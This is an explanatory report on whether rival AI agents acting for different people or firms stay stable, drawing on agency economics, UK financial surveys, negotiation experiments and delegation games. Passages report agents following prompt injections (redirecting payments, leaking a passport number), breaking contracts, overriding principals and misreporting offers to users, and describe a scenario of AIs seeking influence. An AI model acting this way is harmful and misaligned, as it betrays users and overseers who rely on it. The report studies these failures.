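# Competing AI systems that represent different groups of people: whether such arrangements are stable

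## What it means for rival AI systems to represent people, and what counts as stable

Funds, banks and private traders on a modern stock market run software that trades for them. Each program exists to make money for its owner, and in short-term trading one owner's gain is largely another's loss. The owners still expect to stay in charge. They set the limits, check the results and switch a program off if they dislike them, and none expects a rival's software to end up running the exchange. Many of these programs follow simple rules, but some now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read the news, judge whether a price is wrong and decide how to respond. Similar systems have begun to set prices, negotiate and shop for people elsewhere in the economy.

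Some writers on the future of AI hope the whole world could work roughly this way, with many capable AI systems each acting for a different person, firm or state, and rivalry among them keeping any one from taking over. Others doubt that such an arrangement would be stable. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "stable" means.

### Principals, agents and control

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics and law. Here, a principal is the person, firm, group or state on whose behalf an AI acts, and an agent is an AI system that acts for a principal with some freedom in how it does so. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses a more technical test for systems built on language models. To count as an agent, the system must run a loop in which it plans a step, acts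 with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A system that emails a supplier, reads the reply and works out whether to press for a lower price passes this test, but a chatbot that only drafts the email does not. The software around the model turns its outputs into actions and can hold some of them back until a human approves. An agent's freedom can therefore be adjusted, and the same model can be an adviser in one firm and a trader in another.

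Control is the principal's ability to direct, correct, replace and switch off the agent. It differs from alignment, the degree to which the agent's goals match the principal's. Either can exist without the other. A trading program may have goals that differ from the principal's but still have a working off switch, or it may have the principal's goals even though nobody can stop it any more.

Careful instructions do not guarantee alignment. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A stated goal, like an employment contract, never covers every situation that will come up. Developers train a model on rewards and examples that stand in for what they want, and the trained system may pursue something a little different. Economists like to model agents as optimizers, but Hadfield and Koh write that with AI "we cannot be sure what they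 are optimizing".

People in finance have noticed the same parallel. Jonathan Hall, then leaving the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation". According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall stressed that both delegation and the risk that an agent's aims diverge from the principal's are old. But the comparison with human staff has limits. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, at first suggested that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", as TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported. By October the Board had dropped the phrase. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its new warning that AI agents "do not reason like humans"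 and could interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

The relationship usually also includes a third party, the company that built the underlying model, since a fund that deploys an agent seldom builds the model itself. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that surveyed UK financial firms rated most important, and the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of reported supply relationships. Two rival funds may well trade through agents that run on the same company's model. That company is not an agent of either fund in the ordinary sense, but an update to its model can change how both funds trade.

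### One AI in charge, or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the contrast that most later writers use, between a singleton and a multipolar outcome. A singleton is one AI, or one body such as an effective world government, that controls everything that matters. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs or AI owners have comparable power and none dominates. The term covers anything from three or four giant systems monitoring one another to billions of small ones in something like a market. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara in an online reference for AI safety researchers, defines the term more loosely, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition would include a world in which several machines shared power and humans had lost all say, so multipolarity alone does not guarantee people anything.

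*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest picture of what many competing minds might look like. It describes an economy of emulated humans, software copies of particular brains, that multiply, compete for work and own property. Hanson has long argued that people who expect to live alongside intelligent machines should care more about sharing laws with them than about sharing values, since humans mostly get along with strangers whose values they do not know.

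If one system controls everything (a singleton), the outcome depends on that system's goals, and people can't try again if those goals are wrong. With many systems, people can watch the first ones fail and build the next ones better. Other systems have the means to contain a rogue AI, much as a society with some criminals in it can still be orderly. A developer who is six months behind loses market share but not all influence over the future, so there is less reason to skimp on safety to come first. The ordinary assumption that people will go on owning shares and houses also assumes a multipolar world, since under a singleton property would exist only as long as the singleton allowed it.

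Each of these reassurances is conditional. Containment fails if attack is much easier than defence, or if the rival AIs do better by uniting than by checking one another. Repeated tries help only if the early failures are survivable. Competition may also favour agents that spend everything on growth over those that spend effort on what their principals care about. Bostrom's book also treats the multipolar outcome as risky. It considers a world in which cheap digital workers push wages below what a human needs to live on, and one in which a singleton later emerges from among many competitors.

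### How far AIs already act for people

By late 2026 AI agents were common in business, but few had authority over anything large. The most detailed official count is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial conduct regulator. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans then made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could take actions within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin. The firms reported on themselves and do not represent the whole sector.

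JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, had said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026). Elsewhere in finance, firms use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office tasks.

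The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted agentic AI (AI that acts as well as answers) in a way that would threaten the financial system, but that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". In November the committee still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited, Business Quarter reports. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from the same month, nonetheless had a different tone, saying that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

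Individuals outside regulated firms also trade with AI. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a Canadian hydrologist with no trading experience describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that bets around the clock, without supervision, on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The commentary cites reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, are bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. It also fairly objects that the Bank's assessment tracks what regulated firms adopt and would miss thousands of individuals doing this at home. But the figures are second-hand and count accounts rather than money, and prediction markets are small compared with bond or currency markets. The evidence shows that rival AIs can trade for ordinary people with hardly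 any human involvement, but not that this trading is significant enough to affect the wider financial system.

The same commentary puts the algorithmic share of spot currency trading at 70% to 80%. This is mostly an older kind of automation, so the figure doesn't contradict the banks' caution. For example, a program that splits a large order into small ones and feeds them into the market has a little freedom over timing but can't decide whether to buy. Such programs have represented people in markets for decades if every program that acts for someone counts, but they barely represent anyone if representation is measured by how much they decide.

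Pricing and advertising fall somewhere in between. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, and the seller often just chooses the software and a few limits. In online advertising auctions, an advertiser typically sets a budget and a target, and software bids for each viewer just before a page loads. The company that runs the auction often also supplies the bidding software, an arrangement few people would accept from a human broker.

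Shopping lags behind both. In June 2026 consumers and merchants were still using agents mainly for recommendations, with humans making the purchase, according to Breeden, although technology and payment firms were working to automate that last step. Research for the FCA found that a fifth of UK adults, about 11 million people, say they are likely to use AI that acts on their finances within goals they set, though people often do not follow through on such intentions. Even so, the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

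The law of representation is catching up more slowly. UK regulators said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, Legal 500 reports. But a bank that receives an instruction from software also needs to know which system sent it, which customer that system represents and how much authority the customer gave it. Business Quarter lists these among the things financial institutions have yet to establish.

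People still rarely delegate high-stakes tasks to AI agents, so most of the evidence on how rival agents behave in such cases has to come from experiments, mathematical models and the record of simpler algorithms.

### Four questions inside the word "stable"

An arrangement of rival AIs is stable if principals keep control of their agents over time and no single AI, owner or coalition of AIs comes to rule the rest. That is too much to test at once. It breaks down into four questions:

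1. Does each agent serve its principal?
2. Do the agents together produce results that their principals accept?
3. Does the balance between the agents, and between their owners, last?
4. Can people still correct or withdraw their agents years later?

When an AI agent misreads its principal, the error can affect other people through prices. Hadfield and Koh consider AI shoppers that slightly misread what their owners want. If each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want, and the harm is limited to those whose agents bought the wrong thing. But if many agents share a bias, such as favoring one marketplace, prices drift away from real demand, which harms everyone, including people who shop for themselves.

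Joint results belong in the test because principals who do badly out of an arrangement will override their agents, ban them or look for a stronger one. No single principal can fix a bad joint result. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by who governs them. One organisation may run every agent, several may share an agreed set of rules, or agents may meet on open infrastructure with no central authority. With each step away from control by one organisation, the interaction between agents produces failures that no one organisation's controls can reach. A stock exchange, which has a rulebook, is an example of the second setting, and much of the internet is an example of the third. It also matters whose acceptance counts. Two sellers may be delighted with pricing agents that keep prices high, but their customers are also principals and may not accept the arrangement.

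Balance and correction depend on what happens over time, so today's markets provide less evidence about them. An owner with a slightly better agent may earn slightly more, buy more computing power and pull further ahead, or rivals may copy the agent and erase the lead. People can also lose the ability to correct their agents without ever choosing to give it up. The legal right to switch an agent off is little use to a firm that no longer has staff who can do the agent's work. There are early signs of this kind of dependence in the cloud computing that AI runs on. According to Lewis Silkin, many UK financial firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Breeden has said that relying on a human to check every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

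An arrangement can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a seller would accept anything above £100 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to £120, so a deal would create £20 of value to divide. Each has an AI agent do the bargaining. Because negotiators who are willing to walk away tend to get better terms, each owner tells the agent to refuse any deal that brings in less than £15 of the £20. The seller's agent will not go below £115 and the buyer's will not go above £105, so they make no deal. Both agents faithfully followed their owners' instructions, neither gained power over the other, and either owner can still change the instructions. But neither owner gains anything, when a price of £110 would have given them £10 each. Hadfield and Koh raise the general possibility that, because people can choose an AI's preferences far more freely than a human negotiator's, competition between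 them may destroy the value they are bargaining over.

The obvious fix is to let the agents agree to whatever terms they judge best. The machine then gets sold, but each agent's owner has given up some control in order to buy or sell it.

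## Checking that each AI acts for the person it represents

An owner who lets an agent negotiate a sale sees the final price but usually can't tell whether a better one was available, because the owner wasn't there for the bargaining and the buyer keeps secret the most they would have paid. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. They studied it in managers, lawyers and estate agents long before software negotiated sales, and much of the argument about AI is over how far their results apply to it.

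### Agency rent, with an example

The principal-agent problem arises only when the agent's goals differ at least slightly from the principal's and the agent knows or does something the principal can't see. If their goals are identical, the agent's secrets do no harm, and a principal who sees everything can refuse to pay for bad work.

Sometimes the principal lacks information before hiring an agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a used car sale, where the seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer doesn't. Economists call this adverse selection, and people deal with it through tests, trial periods and guarantees. Someone choosing between two AI shopping services faces the same problem, since the services may look alike while one bargains much worse. At other times the principal can't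 see what the agent does once hired, which economists call moral hazard. An employer knows whether the customer bought, but not how hard the salesman tried. The employer can watch the salesman or tie his pay to results.

Tying pay to results usually costs extra. Rauba and colleagues imagine a mine owner who hires a worker to look for gold. A good find brings the owner $2,000 and a poor one $500. A worker who tries hard has a two-in-three chance of a good find, and one who slacks has a one-in-three chance. Trying hard costs the worker the equivalent of $10 in effort. The owner can see what the worker finds but not how hard the worker tried.

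A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by trying, so the owner should expect slacking and an average of $1,000 in gold. If the owner could see effort, they could buy it for $10, and the average would rise to $1,500, or $1,490 after pay. Since the owner can't see effort, they can instead offer a bonus, *b*, for a good find. A worker who tries can expect (2/3)*b* − 10, and one who slacks can expect (1/3)*b*, so trying is worthwhile only if *b* is at least $30. (The paper puts the bonus at $100, but $30 is enough with these numbers.) With a $30 bonus, the worker earns $20 on average for effort that cost $10. The extra $10 is the agency rent, which is what an agent gains because its principal can't see all that it knows and does. The owner keeps $1,480 on average, which is far more than $1,000 but $10 less than if they could see effort.

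The rent exists only because the worker has no money for the owner to take. If the owner could pay $20 for a good find and fine the worker $10 for a poor one, the gap would still be $30, but average pay would fall to $10 and the rent would vanish. Rival workers can't eliminate the rent by offering to take a smaller bonus, because the owner knows that anyone on a smaller bonus would slack. Monitoring can remove the rent, so it is worth up to $10 to this owner.

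AI agents don't fit this picture exactly. Most receive no wage. Hadfield and Koh also point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in theory design an AI's rewards so that it has no incentive to shirk. A rent could still take another form, such as computing time the agent spends on something else or a commission for the company supplying it. Much is also hidden from the principal. Rauba and colleagues note that an agent has usually read material its principal has not, that nobody can easily interpret the numerical settings inside the model, and that an agent's explanation for a decision often comes after the fact.

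Monitoring AI agents also takes a lot of time because they work so fast. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they had begun building tools to do some of the monitoring. Anthropic is an extreme case, but checking can take more time than it is worth elsewhere too. Few people will spend twenty minutes checking how an agent bought a $12 item, even if they suspect it overpaid by two dollars.

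### Whether smarter agents are worse for their principals

A rent of $10 is a nuisance, and economists mostly treat rents that way, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which failures of this kind add up to a catastrophe. In his scenario, AI systems keep pursuing targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, even when those targets no longer match what people want. Some systems begin to seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose the ability to change course.

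Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the economics of agency offers no support for this. If agents do twice as much for us, we probably lose about twice as much to rents and failures, and still come out ahead. Researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are difficult to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse with abler ministers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is a special case needs to argue for it.

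The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took up the royal example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), which lists child rulers whose ministers or guardians removed them. Richard III, the official protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator took the throne. Armstrong argues that economists rarely meet such cases because they study agents in places where strong institutions punish gross betrayal.

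The deposed child rulers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Armstrong looked for rulers who fell, and adult emperors have lost their thrones to advisers too. A reader objected in the discussion of the post that the useful comparison would be whether child rulers fell more often than adult ones, and nobody in the exchange supplied that figure. But Armstrong's main point is that the ministers could get away with taking power, which doesn't depend on how clever they were.

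Hanson's appeal to the models also has a gap, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter. Few models let the agent out-think the principal. The principal normally knows every action open to the agent and designs the pay around them. A mine owner, for example, knows that the worker might slack, and doesn't have to worry that the worker has found a way to sell the mine. The models also usually assume that a court will enforce any lawful contract. Their results are sensitive to detail, so a modest rent in one setting doesn't imply a modest rent in another. The lack of a finding that smarter agents are dangerous is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

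Hanson is right that ability alone is no reason to expect disaster. Patients benefit from doctors who know far more than they do, and a more capable agent also produces more to share. But Armstrong is right that this depends on someone being able to punish betrayal. Armstrong allows that this could be an institution or a rival, and in a world of competing AIs it would often be a rival. It is therefore hard to argue from the economics of agency that such a world is stable. The economics can explain why agents stay cheap to employ and useful while others keep them in check, but it assumes that those checks exist.

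Some experimental evidence supports Armstrong's view that good conduct depends on enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents built on language models negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out. The agents broke the contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding this outright, or having the same agents deal repeatedly, reduced the cheating, but often with a substantial loss of value. The agents made these promises to trading partners, not to their principals, and a principal might be pleased to profit from a broken promise.

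People could of course stop using agents that they can't hold to their terms. They would have to notice the problem first.

### The second principal

An AI shopping agent may in effect have several employers, because the person using it seldom built it. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user.

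Several parties besides the user can influence what an agent does. The developer decides what the model learns in training. Hadfield and Koh note that it also usually adds hidden instructions to the user's prompt. A platform can choose which data to give an agent that is looking for products. Advertisers have a growing reason to influence agents too. They pay for much of the web because people look at it, and if software does the looking, they may spend that money on the software instead. Stocker and Lehr expect some advertising budgets to move from websites to AI developers.

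None of this requires an AI with goals of its own. A shopping agent that always tries one marketplace first may be exactly following instructions from someone the user doesn't know about. The usual remedies don't work well here either, because a user can't outbid a sponsor whose payment is secret, and a bonus for good results doesn't help if the user can't tell when the results are poor. Large firms have some protection because they can train or adapt models themselves, but an ordinary customer can do little except reword the request. Stocker and Lehr add that after an agent has served someone well for a year, that person's trust in it would make a later betrayal harmful.

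There is little direct evidence. Stocker and Lehr reason largely from experience with search engines and social media, not from documented cases of AI agents favoring outside parties for money. An early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in the comments on Hanson's post, found that agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4, the newer model, adhered more rigidly to its training. The developer's influence prevailed over the user's, though not for money, and most people would want that if the user were trying to buy something dangerous.

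### How well agents bargain for people

Most experiments on AI negotiators do not include a second principal. Each agent represents one person and has plain instructions, so any harm to that person comes from the agent's own shortcomings, and the experiments have found many of these.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its user's budget, and the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed buyers never to exceed the budget and sellers never to go below cost. They set some budgets too low for any sensible deal to see whether agents would walk away.

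Most models followed instructions most of the time. Buyers went over budget at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B also sold below cost in 7.9% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the best-performing seller. All the overspending happened when the budget was below the retail price, so it affected the users with the smallest budgets.

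Users with large budgets had a different problem. Their agents stopped bargaining once the price was within the budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents paid more than the retail price. In these cases, the seller had typically asked for the budget early on, the buyer had revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller had then raised its price to match.

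These models date from 2025 at the latest, and newer models tend to be better at things like following a spending limit. Leaking secrets may be harder to fix. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download, all from 2025 or 2026, on refunds, bills, deposits and private sales. Each agent had a limit it must not cross, a range of offers it had to ask about before accepting, and private facts about its user. An episode counted as a faithful success if it ended correctly (with a deal if an acceptable one existed, and otherwise without one) and the agent kept to its limit, asked when required and revealed no private facts. A simple hand-written program succeeded in 92% of episodes. The language models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one of these three rules.

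Models crossed their client's limit in 1% to 26% of episodes, but revealed it to the other side in 2% to 80%. In a billing dispute, one model asked for $165 while mentioning that its client would settle at or above $145, and got $145. Liu measured the effect of such disclosures by adding one sentence stating the limit to the hand-written program's messages. The program's average share of the available gain, where 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get, fell from 0.70 to zero. For two language models, the share fell by about 0.3 in cases where they made a deal both with and without the added sentence and had not already revealed the limit. These losses are close to a worst case because Liu's scripted opponent exploited every disclosure, while real AI opponents often miss them. The study also left out the strongest commercial models.

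Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, did include strong commercial models of the time: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with the older GPT-4.1. It scores a purchase by the share of the possible gain that the buyer's agent secures:

score = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

In the earlier machine example, with limits of £100 and £120, a price of £110 scores 0.5 and £118 scores 0.1. The agents nearly always completed the purchase, but their scores clustered around zero, which means they paid almost exactly the most their users would have accepted. They did better at arranging meetings but still scored below the midpoint on average. Telling the agents to push hard for the user helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling.

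A clever seller can't fully explain the buyers' poor results, because the seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which did just as badly as a buyer against itself. The seller always spoke first, and its opening price was always above the buyer's limit. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers largely determine the outcome when AI agents negotiate. Their agents worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators (2026)* describes agents that disclose too early, concede far too much and prefer a bad agreement to none. These habits would be pleasant in an assistant that answers questions, but they help the other side in a negotiation.

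More choice doesn't necessarily help an agent of this kind. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer gained only if the purchase included everything asked for, and gained more if the price was lower. When the customers' agents received the three best matches, two of the models came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also favored the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third, so a business in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

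### How easily the other side can manipulate them

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using invented awards, fake reviews, food-poisoning scares about competitors, or text made to look like system instructions. This last trick, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and may confuse the two. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the cheating business.

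Better models have probably solved the crude versions of the problem, but others remain. The models in Liu's study, which were mostly newer but also mostly small, followed injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases that contained them. One model gave out the customer's passport number and home address in response to a message claiming that a compliance check required them. False deadlines and made-up legal limits had little effect by comparison. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, three of the four models rarely declined manipulative meeting requests, and their users got substantially worse results.

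Persuasion can also work without any technical trick. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

A manipulated agent is a particular problem for an arrangement that depends on rivals checking one another. The owner can still shut the agent down, and the agent may have no bad goals, but it serves someone else as long as the manipulation works.

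### Stronger agents, and losers who don't notice

If agents differ in skill, the person with the better agent should get the better deal. Zhu and colleagues ran matched negotiations, first with DeepSeek-R1 as both buyer and seller, then with a weaker model in one of the roles. A weaker seller cut the average price by 7% to 14%, while a weaker buyer raised it by 1% to 2%. This suggests that a poor seller loses more money for its client than a poor buyer does, but the figures come from only 39 products. The average price was also about $1.4 million, so houses must largely determine the result.

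Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is more convincing because the people and goods were real. In December 2025, 69 employees each spent a few minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded for them on the company's messaging system without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The version that counted used only Opus, and its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

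On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. It also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one version and Opus in another, and ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them in each. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a weak ability to tell the difference. Participants also had little reason to care about losing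 a few dollars to a colleague. The finding would be more worrying if it held for rents or salaries.

Instructions made less difference than the model. Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, these participants did not sell for significantly more or buy for less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. People who can't afford the better model therefore won't make up the difference by wording their instructions carefully.

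In *Project Swap*, each agent chatted with its person for five minutes and then ranked ten books as it thought the person would. It put 61% of pairs in the same order as the person did, where guessing would get 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, the market fell short far more because agents didn't know enough about the people they represented than because they traded badly. In *Project Deal*, one agent had bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

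### What a principal can measure

How often an agent closes deals is the easiest measure to collect, but one of the least informative about whether it acts for the person it represents. The agents in *SocialReasoning-Bench* closed nearly all their purchases but gave the other side nearly all the gain. In Liu's tests, models that made more deals were generally more faithful, but this did not guarantee faithfulness in any single deal.

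Before handing over authority, a principal can run trial negotiations in which both sides' limits are known, then calculate the agent's share of the gain from the price. Because a good price can be luck, Microsoft also scores due diligence, meaning how often the agent's choices match those of a simple rule-following negotiator that gathers information first, opens high and concedes late. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of purchases, so it was negotiating carelessly. The three newer models bargained diligently and still got poor results about 90% of the time, so telling them to be more careful would not fix the problem.

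*When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)*, a study of bargaining between firms in supply chains, uses game theory to compare an agent's conduct with what perfectly rational bargainers would do given what each side knows. This shows whether the agent created value, gave it to the other side, or destroyed it by stalling. A firm would want different fixes for giving value away and for stalling.

Trials can also test what an agent knows about its principal by having both rank the same options, as in *Project Swap*. They can measure how much a leak hurts the principal by running the same negotiation with and without the sentence that reveals the secret. The choice of opponent matters a good deal in all these trials, because agents will meet both polite counterparts and ones that lie, and an agent that looks competent against the first may fail badly against the second.

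Once the agent is at work, its owner no longer knows the other side's limit and can't calculate the share of the gain. Several useful checks remain:

- **Deals against the limit in force at the time.** When Liu's simulated users tightened their instructions partway through, 13% of the later agreements met only the old limit.
- **Messages sent to the other side.** A search for the user's limit and private facts will catch the plainest leaks, though not a paraphrase or a pattern of concessions that gives the limit away.
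- **Deals that land exactly on the limit.** A cluster of them suggests that the other side knows where it is.
- **The agent's reports against the record.** One of Liu's models asked its user to approve a sum that the other side had not offered in 27% of episodes.

Software can do most of this checking, which matters if people have no time to read what their agents write. A spending limit is even easier to check, because the program that carries out the agent's actions can enforce it. When Liu tested this kind of enforcement on one model, it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements but none of the leaks, because the program didn't read the messages.

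Asking users whether they are happy is not a substitute for testing how well an agent serves them. Anthropic had to run the same market several times with different models to see that Haiku's users were losing money. A firm that makes thousands of similar purchases can do something close to this by assigning them at random to agents from two suppliers and comparing the average prices. Someone who sells one house in ten years can't, and would have to rely on other people's tests.

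Random comparison is also one of the few ways to detect that an agent is serving a second principal. An agent that steers its users towards a sponsor may never break a limit or leak a secret, so it would pass every check on the list. The bias shows up only when the agent is compared with others that don't share it, so comparing two suppliers with the same sponsor would miss it. A supplier can also change its model or its hidden instructions at any time, so a clean result is valid only until the next update.

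## Working out what happens when loyal AIs meet

An agent could pass all these tests and its principal could still do badly, because the result also depends on what the other side's agent does. Two loyal agents that each make the best available choice can leave both principals worse off than they needed to be.

### Two cars and two routes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example in which two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger, choose between a motorway (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2, but congestion reduces these values by 3 if both cars choose A and by 2 if both choose B. In the paper, the passengers may want something different from their cars. We assume here that each passenger wants exactly what their car wants, so both cars are perfectly loyal. The table gives car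 1's payoff first.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does best by taking A, whatever the other does. If the other car takes A, taking A gives 3 instead of 2, and if the other takes B, it gives 6 instead of 0. So both take A and each passenger gets 3, although splitting up would give them an average of 4. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither car can gain by changing its choice alone.

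Making the cars more loyal or better at choosing a route wouldn't help, because neither car has made a mistake or betrayed its passenger. The passengers wouldn't both agree to a simple order to split up, because the one on B would get 2 instead of 3. Both gain only if they take turns or the one on A compensates the other, and neither car can arrange that by itself.

Sourbut and colleagues call this kind of situation a delegation game. Several principals each hand their choices to an agent, and the agents play against one another. Every outcome has two sets of scores, one for how well it meets the agents' goals and one for how well it serves the principals.

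Such a game can go wrong through a failure of control, where an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together. "Control" here has a narrower sense than the ability to correct an agent or switch it off. Both kinds of failure can come from poor alignment or poor capability. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger wanted a sea view has a control problem due to alignment, while one that miscalculates the journey has one due to capability. Cars that get in each other's way have a cooperation problem, which is due to alignment if their goals conflict because each aims to have the motorway to itself, and due to capability if they have no way to make a plan together.

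### What loyalty can't guarantee

Measuring how well an agent's goals match its principal's is harder than it sounds, because the same preferences can be written on different scales. An agent that scores two routes 60 and 20 wants the same thing as a passenger who scores them 6 and 2. Sourbut and colleagues therefore rescale the scores before comparing them. They list an agent's score for every possible outcome, subtract a baseline such as the average, and divide by the overall size of what remains. They do the same for the principal. The alignment between the two is then

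IA = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖

where û is the principal's rescaled list, u is the agent's, and ‖û − u‖ is the distance between them. Identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite ones give 0. Suppose a passenger prefers the beachfront, so that B pays 6 and A pays 2, with the same congestion penalties as before. With ordinary straight-line distance, a car that still follows the original scores has an alignment of only about 0.16 with this passenger.

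An agent's individual capability is 1 if it makes its best reply to what the others do, and 0 if it makes its worst. The group's capability depends on how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best average they could reach. Two cars score 0 on this measure if they both take A, and 1 if they take turns.

Agents that are perfectly aligned with the groups they represent, and perfectly capable individually, can still cause those groups almost any loss. Suppose two firms' agents can each contribute to a joint project or hold back. If both contribute, each firm gets 99. If only one contributes, its firm gets nothing and the other firm gets 100. If both hold back, each firm gets 1. Each agent does slightly better for its firm by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and each firm gets 1 instead of 99. That loss is 98% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes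 for either firm, and more extreme payoffs can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that agents can lose nearly everything even when their goals are almost identical.

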